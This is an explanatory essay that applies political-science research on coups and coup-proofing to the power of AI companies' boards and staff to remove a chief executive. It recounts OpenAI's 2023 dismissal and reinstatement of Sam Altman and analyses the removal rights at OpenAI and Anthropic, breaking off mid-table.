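# Can an AI company's board or staff remove its leader? Evidence from research on coups and coup-proofing

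## What coup research studies and how far it applies to a company

A company's board of directors hires its chief executive and can dismiss them. Several AI companies also give a nonprofit board, a trust or a safety committee some power to overrule or replace the people who run the company. Such a power can fail in practice even when it is legally beyond dispute. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts how the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, voted in November 2023 to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed the decision after nearly all the staff threatened to quit.

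Political scientists study how rulers stop armed subordinates from overthrowing them, and how the subordinates sometimes succeed anyway. They have records of hundreds of attempts to remove a leader from within, while AI companies have had only a handful of comparable episodes. That larger record makes it useful to ask how much of the research a director, an employee or an investor can apply.

### The terms

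An *internal check* is a person or body inside an organisation with the power to overrule, restrain or dismiss its leader. Examples include a board and a safety committee that can block a product's release. Some internal checks hold a *removal right*, the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, a director or a trustee.

A *coup* is an illegal attempt by members of a state's own elite, usually soldiers, to unseat its ruler. This definition closely follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which compared fourteen earlier lists of coups and found that scholars had counted different things. The target must be the head of the government, whom the paper calls the "chief executive", so a police mutiny over rations does not count. The attempt must come from inside the state, which rules out invasions and popular revolts, and it must involve a visible move to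 claim power, though not necessarily violence. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The group that deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow in 1991 held power for three, so its attempt counts as a failure. When an attempt began in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell immediately added it to the online version of the list and promised to code the outcome within a week.

Edward Luttwak's 1969 handbook on coups gives an older definition that explains more about how a coup works. Plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state apparatus, then use it to cut the government off from the rest. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) takes a further point from Luttwak, that the rest of the government and the population must accept the new authorities soon after the quick seizure, because a small group cannot hold down a whole state by itself.

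*Coup-proofing* is what a ruler does to make a coup less likely, or less likely to succeed. Quinlivan studied it in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, where methods ranged from giving relatives key posts to building a second army. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) limits the term to measures that reduce soldiers' ability to mount a coup, such as rotating their commanders, while *Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012) also includes measures that reduce their willingness. The broader definition suits companies better because it covers a chief executive who gives staff shares to make them less willing to act against their leader.

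*Counterbalancing* is a method of coup-proofing in which the ruler sets up armed forces outside the regular army's command, such as a presidential guard or a militia, so that they can resist the army if it moves against the ruler. Each such force is a *counterweight*. The term has to be reversed when applied to a company, because a safety committee or a trust is supposed to be able to resist the chief executive rather than protect them.

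### Why the research is about insiders

Regime insiders removed most of the authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik listed 316 such leaders who had held office for at least a day, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Removal by insiders is still the most common ending when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded.

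Svolik argues that few dictators control enough resources to rule alone. They need the support of generals, party officials or old elite families, and these allies are also the people best placed to remove them. Svolik considers their threat to do so the only effective restraint on a dictator who wants to take more power at their expense. A chief executive depends on senior staff in much the same way, which is the main reason to think the research might apply to companies.

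The 68 percent figure applies poorly to companies. Svolik calls any forced removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers take part, so the figure includes both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the Ghanaian officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in 1966. Svolik leaves out constitutional exits, including votes by a ruling body, which are the closest equivalent in a dictatorship to a board vote. The figure is also a share of leaders who fell, so it doesn't measure how often insiders try and fail.

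### The data and their main weakness

Researchers use lists of coups to study attempts and failures. Powell and Thyne started with 2,141 candidate events from earlier lists and removed roughly 800, including 171 that they could not confirm had happened, 167 that involved no open challenge to the ruler, and 45 that were lawful. Their final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* is broader, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Albrecht and colleagues compiled another list, covering all countries from 1950 to 2017, and used it partly to cross-check the others.

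To test whether coup-proofing works, researchers also need records of what rulers did. The political scientist Erica De Bruin (2021) assembled a dataset on 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, recording who commands each force and how the state staffs, equips and deploys it. Case studies add details that such datasets lack, especially who stood aside during an attempt and why. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) uses sixteen case studies alongside statistics.

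Coup data mostly leave out plots that never became open attempts. Powell and Thyne deliberately exclude plots and rumours, because small plots never reach the newspapers and governments invent others to justify a crackdown. Sudduth also notes that officers are more likely to attempt a coup when they expect to succeed. The success rate of about one half is therefore the rate among people who thought their chances were good, and it excludes officers who considered a coup and decided against it.

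The bigger problem is that the rulers who take precautions are the ones who fear coups. Sudduth cites a comparison of two wartime governments. Saddam Hussein, who had good reason to fear the Iraqi army, purged and reshuffled its officers and built paramilitary forces, while the leaders of North Vietnam felt safer and relaxed their political controls. To see how this can mislead a researcher, suppose fifty rulers each face a 20 percent chance of a coup attempt in a given year, and each sets up a presidential guard that cuts the risk to 10 percent. Fifty other rulers face a 2 percent risk and have no guard. A researcher who compares the two groups will find attempts five times as common among rulers with guards, and may conclude that guards provoke coups, although in this example they halve the risk.

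De Bruin finds that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new counterweight, and argues that the new force provokes them by angering the army. But, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* points out, De Bruin concedes that the evidence cannot rule out the possibility that threatened rulers both counterbalance more and face more attempts. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from the idea that a ruler's choice of moment is essential to whether coup-proofing succeeds. If so, the cases on record are disproportionately ones where the ruler judged the moment good.

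The results also depend on how researchers measure counterbalancing. According to Sudduth's review, Powell found fewer coup attempts where paramilitary forces were large relative to the army, but no effect from the number of separate military organisations. Both are reasonable measures. For this reason, Jerg Gutmann of the University of Hamburg, who praises De Bruin's data, wanted to see the old and new measures side by side. Gutmann also doubts that counterbalancing prevents coups at all.

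Comparisons between companies would have the same problem. A founder who fears dismissal bargains for extra votes, and directors who distrust a chief executive ask for more oversight. If those companies then have more leadership disputes, the safeguards may not be the cause.

### Matching the roles

In 1978 the sociologists Zald and Berger described conflict inside organisations, including corporations, in political terms. They distinguished the coup d'état from bureaucratic insurgency and the mass movement. When a leader is removed, the roles in a state and a company correspond roughly as follows.

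| In a state | In a company | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Chief executive | Gives orders that other people must carry out |
| Officers | Senior staff | Lead groups of their own and can bring them along or hold them back |
| Soldiers | Employees | Decide, by obeying or refusing, whether an order has any effect |
| Foreign backer | Investor or government | Supplies money, protection or other support from outside |

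The table has no row for the board, because few dictatorships have a body that can dismiss the ruler and count on a court to back it. The closest equivalent may be a civilian minister who tries to unseat a ruler without first securing the army's support. Powell and Thyne observe that civilians in a government often start a coup alone, and that the military decides later whether it will succeed. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, led an attempt in 1962 that failed because he lacked support across the armed forces. Directors who vote to dismiss a popular chief executive are in a similar position, because they can start the removal alone but other people will determine whether it succeeds.

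### Where the comparison breaks down

People have accused both sides at OpenAI of a coup. On the day the board fired Sam Altman, an observer quoted by Fortune (2023) called it "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985", the year Apple parted with Steve Jobs. Others have used the same word for the staff revolt that brought Altman back. Neither would count as a coup on Powell and Thyne's list, even if OpenAI were a country, because the directors used a power they held and the employees threatened to resign, which they were free to do. Powell and Thyne treat lawful pressure as ordinary politics, so they did not count a Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008. From here on, "coup" refers only to states, "dismissal" to a board's removal of a chief executive, and "resistance" to staff opposition to a dismissal.

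A board can lawfully remove a company's leader, which makes an attempt less risky than a coup. Directors can meet, take advice and vote without committing a crime, and if they fail they risk their seats and reputations, while a failed coup plotter may face prison or death. Resistance is also less risky, because an employee who sides with the dismissed leader is not joining one side of an armed confrontation.

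Svolik names two conditions that set dictatorships apart, and a company meets neither of them. The first is that no independent authority can enforce an agreement between the ruler and the ruler's allies. Courts can settle who holds which office in a company and whether a vote was valid, though a judge who confirms a new chief executive cannot make several hundred engineers want to work for that person. The second is that violence is the final arbiter, which is not true of boardroom disputes. De Bruin (2019) found in *Will there be blood?* that people died in just under half of coup attempts, and even a bloodless coup carries the threat of force.

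Staff can also leave for a rival, which gives them leverage that soldiers usually lack, since soldiers who dislike a new ruler can rarely move together to equivalent jobs in another country. OpenAI employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone (Fortune, 2023). An offer like that makes quitting much less of a sacrifice, so a board can win every legal argument and still lose nearly all its staff.

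### Which findings carry over

The findings about force do not apply to a company. Coup researchers ask whether a larger military budget helps officers seize strategic locations, whether rival units will fight each other, and whether a failed coup grows into a civil war. Companies have no counterpart to any of this. The finding that half of all coups succeed also can't be used to estimate the chance that a dismissal will hold, because the acts, the risks and the people who choose to try are all different.

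Findings about expectations apply more readily to a company, since they never depended much on shooting. De Bruin notes that plotters who can coordinate widely beforehand may not need to move troops and can simply announce that they have taken power. The announcement works if enough people believe that everyone else will go along with it. An email naming an interim chief executive depends on the same belief and can fail if too few people hold it.

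The findings about incentives also apply to companies. In the 2018 article, De Bruin concludes that counterweights make coups fail mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less by making it hard for different forces to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for example, have a reason to resist because they expect the new rulers to demote or disband them. In a company, each group's incentives depend on what it stands to lose if the leader goes or stays. Those losses may involve share values or promotions, which the organisation chart doesn't show.

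Svolik also regards secrecy as a source of trouble among a dictator's allies, and as the one that institutions can reduce. When councils meet regularly under known rules, the allies can see early whether the ruler is taking more power than agreed, and they are less likely to start a needless fight over a misunderstanding. Directors who hear about their company only from its chief executive have the same problem, and Svolik's remedy could apply to them too because it doesn't require an army.

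The fear of ending up on the losing side is harder to classify, because it depends on what people expect others to do, but in a state much of its force comes from the threat of violence. An officer who backs the wrong faction may be killed, while an engineer who does so may lose a job and some unvested shares, and can often find another employer within weeks. People in companies probably do watch each other before they commit, as officers do, but coup records can't show how strongly this fear holds them back, because nearly everyone in those records had more to fear.

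## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back and three of the four had lost their seats. The dismissal lasted five days, two short of the seven that Powell and Thyne require for a coup to count as successful.

### The board and its authority

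OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for its research. The nonprofit's board governed both and had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

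The outside directors held no shares in OpenAI. As directors of a charity, they had to serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever people can) benefits all of humanity, and they owed no duty to investors in the business. Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Its contracts did give it an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and a part in "major decisions" that affected its use of that technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). OpenAI changed much of this when it restructured in 2025.

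On paper, then, four directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone else. Four was the smallest possible majority on the six-member board, and Altman and Brockman held the other two seats, so all four had to agree.

### Friday to Wednesday

Much of what happened inside OpenAI became public only in 2026, at the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, its leaders and Microsoft. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that the four directors signed a document on Thursday 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

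OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal the next day. Its statement said that the board had reviewed Altman's conduct and concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it hard for the directors to do their job, and that they no longer had confidence in him. The statement gave no example of what he had concealed or said, and it described Murati's qualifications at greater length than Altman's failings.

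It also said that Brockman would give up the chair and stay on as president. He quit that afternoon, as TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Three more departures were reported that day, including that of research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Microsoft had no say in the dismissal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he knew nothing about it until someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him, The Wealth Advisor reports. Nadella thought a director should have called Microsoft first because it was OpenAI's largest investor. He then asked board members for specifics and got no clear answer. "Amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

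Over the weekend both sides looked for outside help. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff. The directors talked to Anthropic, a rival AI company, according to Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). On the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which would have given the board a ready-made management team. Sutskever opposed the idea and did not know which company had approached the other. He recalled that Toner supported it most, and said it was dropped soon after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

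At some point after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her reading of the charity's purpose is at least arguable, since the mission concerned humanity and did not require OpenAI to survive, but it was hard to tell that to people who worked there.

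By Sunday the directors were losing Murati, their interim chief executive. Trial exhibits include 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged in the 14 hours from early Sunday evening. According to Field's account of them, the board was negotiating over Altman's return while preparing to go on without him. D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept some arrangement, but Altman wrote that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. In the early hours of Monday Altman asked Murati whether things looked good or bad, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." He offered to "just walk away if that helps". Murati told him the directors had given her all their reasons he could not be chief executive, and wanted a new person in the job that night.

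That person was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return* (2026), the board replaced Murati with him when she moved to bring Altman back, and the text messages do mention that she had rehired Altman. Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Both accounts may be true. The board had announced its "utmost confidence" in Murati on Friday, and before Monday morning it had replaced her with someone few staff knew.

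The directors also put out a second statement on Sunday, saying that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They gave a little more detail than they had on Friday, but still no example. Murati told Nadella that she would not sign the statement.

By 20 November, Microsoft had offered to hire every OpenAI employee into the new subsidiary, under Altman and Brockman, so the staff had somewhere to go if they left. Nadella had also assured customers that Microsoft was still committed to its partnership with OpenAI (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). On the evening of Monday 20 November, he said publicly that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would want changes in how OpenAI was governed (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*).

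The same morning, employees published a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They attacked the way the board had acted and said the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Among the board's errors they listed the replacement of Murati, who was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, which surprised people at the time. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he posted that day, as quoted by PYMNTS.

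The board kept legal control after Sutskever changed sides. With Altman and Brockman gone, four directors remained, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could outvote him. They held out through Monday, although nearly the whole company had signed the staff letter by the evening. Murati had told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want him in charge of artificial general intelligence. Venture capitalists with money in OpenAI were now also backing the staff and looking for legal ways to force the board to reverse its decision, according to Today in the Markets' *OpenAI’s future hangs in balance amid standoff between staff and board*.

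Talks continued through Tuesday, and the parties settled that night. By Wednesday 22 November, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Altman was chief executive again and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were off the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive who now chairs the board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The directors still gained something, since Altman had to accept an internal investigation of his conduct. A special committee that included Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out.

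Microsoft still had no vote, but it had influence over who might fill further board seats. According to an unredacted exhibit reported by GeekWire, Altman and senior Microsoft executives discussed possible directors by text that November. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, formerly of Google Cloud. Nadella objected to Greene and one other person because of their ties to competitors. A candidate he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in 2024. At trial, Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them, GeekWire reported.

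### How many people signed

Reports of the letter give different totals, mostly because people kept signing during the day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* gives about 500 names at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gives 738 at 5:10 pm Eastern time. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, by the end of the day.

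That is the highest exact count on record and the best one to use. Field reported a slightly higher figure, "more than 750," but without an exact number or time. Sherwood News later used 702, probably from an earlier version of the list, when it analyzed how many signers had left.

How quickly employees signed the letter matters more than the last few signatures. About two thirds of the company had signed by the time it became public, so most of the organising had already happened over the weekend, while the directors were still debating who should be chief executive.

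### What the directors knew and when

Sutskever revealed in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He objected to the word "planning", because for most of that time removing Altman "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons.

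After some conversations, the outside directors asked Sutskever to collect evidence. He produced a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. A second memo criticised Brockman. Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the three outside directors, in a self-deleting email, because he was afraid of leaks. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

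A serious weakness of the memo was its reliance on Murati, who supplied most or all of its screenshots and several of its stories. One section claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. The memo recommended that the directors talk to certain employees, but Sutskever could recall no discussion among the directors about doing so. Asked why he had not checked, he said that it didn't occur to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

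The directors kept their plan secret to protect it, so they could not test it. If they had interviewed ten employees about Altman, he would have heard of it. They also could not find out how the staff would react to his dismissal. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He called the process rushed and said this was because the board was inexperienced.

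There was another reason to hurry, though no witness puts it quite this way. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and told Altman at least once that he supported asking her to leave. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director about McCauley's position on removing Toner. If Toner had left and a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would have been split three to three, and Sutskever would have lost the majority he had waited a year for.

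Murati's video testimony, shown to the jury in May 2026, bears on whether the complaints were true. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release and, when asked, said he had not been telling the truth. She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her as saying her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

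Murati already had these concerns before 2023. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently given it to him. Yet at trial she described her concerns as "completely management related", a weaker charge than the board's. The press had earlier reported that she complained to the board about Altman before the dismissal, which she denied (Fortune, 2024). Toner testified that conversations with Murati were a significant factor in the decision, which contradicts that denial.

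Toner's own reasons were about oversight. She testified that the process began with an approach from Sutskever and that the decision had "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) reported that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board. For example, she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. This didn't surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial.

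Toner was harshest about Murati, whom she called "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal. Murati had not told her own team that she had helped bring it about. Toner said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The remark describes an interim leader's position well, because the staff would judge the dismissal partly by whether Murati seemed to believe in it, even though she seems to have been basing her own judgment on their reaction.

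All these witnesses have a personal interest in how the events are seen. Toner lost her seat and has reason to defend her decision. Murati and Sutskever each run a rival AI company. When Sutskever testified, he also still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed that it was probably paying his lawyers. But Murati and Sutskever had both stopped supporting the dismissal within days, so by 2026 they had reason to say that the complaints had been a misunderstanding. Neither did, which makes their evidence about Altman's conduct more credible than Toner's alone.

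No court has ruled on whether the board was right about Altman. Elon Musk sued OpenAI and asked, among other things, for Altman's removal from the board. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form covered only timing, as The Decoder points out, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

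### Why the dismissal failed

People who have studied these five days disagree about why the board lost. Some think the directors were vague because they had no details that would have persuaded anyone. What has emerged since partly supports this. The memo relied heavily on one source and nobody checked it, and Nadella, who wanted to know the reasons, came away suspecting "jealousies". But Murati's sworn answer about the safety review is first-hand and specific, and it concerns what the board existed to supervise. The evidence better fits a narrower explanation, that the directors had a case but couldn't make it briefly. Sutskever said his memo painted a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence". Fifty-two pages of such evidence can justify a loss of trust among directors who have read it all, but contain nothing that would convince an engineer in a two-line announcement.

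Others think the board had a case but failed to explain it. If so, people who heard the reasons should have accepted the dismissal more readily than people who didn't. The behavior of the two insiders who knew most counts against this view. Sutskever wrote the memo and changed sides in three days. Murati supplied much of it, heard the directors' reasons again over the weekend, and signed the letter first. Defenders of the view can answer that the other 700 or so signers had heard almost nothing, and that Murati, the one person who might have vouched for the complaints, stayed silent.

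It is hard to know how the staff would have reacted to the explanation, because it came after Altman had returned, when they no longer had a decision to make. Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI", and accused the company of trying to intimidate her into restoring Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. She gave a fuller account on a podcast in 2024.

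A third group says that money and Microsoft would have decided the outcome whatever the board had said. Many employees owned equity whose value depended on the company's prospects, and Microsoft's offer had made it easy to quit. On this view, resistance should be strongest where a dismissal would hurt employees most and they could leave with little loss. At a company with worthless shares and no rival employer offering jobs, the same dismissal should stand. The timing gives this view some support, since most of the signatures came after Microsoft had offered places to everyone. Nadella also said openly that "We wanted to hang on to the band" and that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk.

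Microsoft could also wait. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology. The directors had no such fallback once the talks with Anthropic ended.

However, money doesn't explain why Brockman and the three others left on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Sutskever said he had not been worried about his equity that weekend, though on his lawyer's instructions he refused to say what it was worth. Because 97 percent of the staff signed, too few people held out to show whether those with less money at stake were less willing to sign.

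The remaining explanation is that the staff were right and OpenAI would have collapsed without Altman. Sutskever said he voted to reinstate him because he feared that the instability would destroy the company, and called his vote "a Hail Mary". Murati said much the same in an interview on 4 June 2026, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), but reports of it differ on an important detail. According to Shopifreaks, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reports her as saying that it would have "imploded" without her own involvement.

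If the company depended on Altman himself, it should have begun to lose customers and funding, and its research should have stalled, even if nobody had organised a walkout. In that case, the board misjudged his value. If the company depended on the staff staying together, the danger came from their threat to leave. When 747 people predict that a company will collapse and promise to leave, the prediction tends to come true whether or not the dismissed chief executive was good at the job. The board's mistake would then have been to misjudge how the staff would respond.

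The signers' later behavior doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Sherwood News found that only 41 of the 702 signers it counted, about 6 percent, had left by September 2024. That fits a wish to keep the company together, but the signers had got what they asked for, so it doesn't show how many would have carried out their threat. OpenAI kept growing after Sutskever left in May 2024 and Murati left that autumn, but they left months apart, which gave the company time to adjust that it would not have had in the week before Thanksgiving.

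Even if the forecast that OpenAI would collapse was correct, it would not settle whether the board should have given way. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve its mission, but that these were not such circumstances. Toner evidently had a different threshold. A director may accept losing the company to stop a chief executive they think is unfit to control a dangerous technology, but will not accept it to remove one they think is a bad manager.

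Choosing among these explanations is hard because the directors kept silent, the staff had money at stake, a rich partner offered them jobs and the interim leader changed sides, all within about seventy-two hours. Separating the causes would require a dismissal in which only some of them were present, such as one where the board published its evidence on the first day but the staff had just as much to lose.

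## Finding out who can legally dismiss the leader

In November 2023, any four of OpenAI's six directors could dismiss Sam Altman. OpenAI has since rebuilt its structure, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. At both companies, several bodies now share the power to remove the leader, and some of them can replace the members of others. Directors who misunderstand these powers may hold a vote that a court later throws out, so it makes sense to work out who legally holds them before asking how the staff will react.

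### Four questions for any company

1. Who can dismiss the chief executive?
2. Who appoints and removes those people?
3. Who can remove the appointers?
4. Who can change the rules?

In an ordinary company, the board selects and oversees the chief executive, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them. Nobody can dismiss a shareholder, though someone with enough money can buy the shares. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, changing a company's charter normally requires a proposal from the board and then a majority of the shareholders' votes. Holders of a class of shares generally also get a separate vote on a change that would damage that class's rights.

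It helps to name the people who can dismiss the leader and count their votes. If a foundation appoints a board and the same people sit on both, the company has one group of decision-makers, even if the organizational chart shows two. A right to fill four seats gives less control while one of them is empty. Some powers also expire on a set date or when a particular person leaves, so the answers may be different next year.

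Whoever can change a company's governing rules can take away the powers those rules grant, including the power to dismiss the leader. For example, a trust that can replace most of a board keeps that power only as long as the people who can abolish the trust choose not to.

Most of the rules on who can dismiss a company's leader are in its charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) and bylaws. A listed company in the United States files both publicly, along with an annual proxy statement that shows who holds the votes. Trust agreements and shareholder agreements often stay private, and one of them may contain the rule that decides a dispute.

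### OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control. The corporation's board can dismiss Altman with four votes if all seven directors take part. The Foundation appoints all the directors and can remove them, so if they refused to dismiss him, it could replace them with people who would.

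That second route is weakened because nearly every Foundation director also sits on the business's board, as Fortune (2026) reported. If the business's directors voted to keep Altman, the Foundation's directors would have to overrule a decision most of them had just taken part in, by removing themselves or their colleagues. Altman had a seat on both boards when OpenAI restructured, so he had a vote at each step.

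The Foundation has no shareholders, and its board chooses its own new members. State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue them, but lawsuits are a slow way to settle who should run a company.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware matter more for changing the rules, since OpenAI's structure rests partly on an agreement with them. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if the structure stopped the company from going public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he said. This is only a forecast, but modifying the agreement would be a way to change the Foundation's powers that does not begin with a shareholder vote.

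#### What the other shareholders can do

The business's other shareholders can also remove directors, by a two-thirds vote that excludes the Foundation. But they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation names the replacements.

At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 percent of the business, Microsoft 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. If votes follow ownership, a removal would need two thirds of the 74 points held outside the Foundation, or about 49.3. Microsoft could block a removal, because the other shareholders' 47 points would fall 2.3 short. To carry one, Microsoft would need another 22.3 points, nearly half of what those shareholders hold.

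Microsoft could lose its ability to block a vote by itself if OpenAI issues new shares. Suppose the new shares amount to 10 percent of the enlarged company, and neither Microsoft nor the Foundation buys any. The Foundation's stake falls to 23.4 percent and Microsoft's to 24.3 percent, while the other shareholders' combined stake rises to 52.3 percent. Two thirds of the votes outside the Foundation is now about 51.1 percent of the total, which the others could reach without Microsoft if they all agreed. Microsoft loses its veto once the new shares make up about 6.5 percent of the company. The October 2025 percentages are therefore a poor guide to who can block a vote after a large fundraising round, and checking whether Microsoft has a veto in 2026 requires the current share register.

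The one-third limit does more to protect the board. The board has seven directors, so shareholders can remove at most two in a twelve-month period. They would need two rounds to remove a majority, and by the second the Foundation will have filled the first two seats. Shareholders can punish individual directors, but they cannot take over the board unless the Foundation cooperates.

Shareholders could still undermine a dismissal after a close vote. If the business's directors dismissed Altman by four votes to three, and angry shareholders then removed two of the four, the three who wanted to keep him would outnumber the remaining two until the Foundation filled the seats. A Foundation that supports the dismissal should have replacements ready before the shareholders vote.

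### Anthropic before and after its public offering

Anthropic's rules changed twice in the autumn of 2026, so an account from even a few months earlier can be out of date. The company amended its charter in September and planned further changes for its public offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic 2026).

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held the board's seven seats in early October. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company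 Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

The offering changed how the votes for these seats are distributed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, provides for five classes of stock. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains how these classes separate financial stakes from voting power.

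| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
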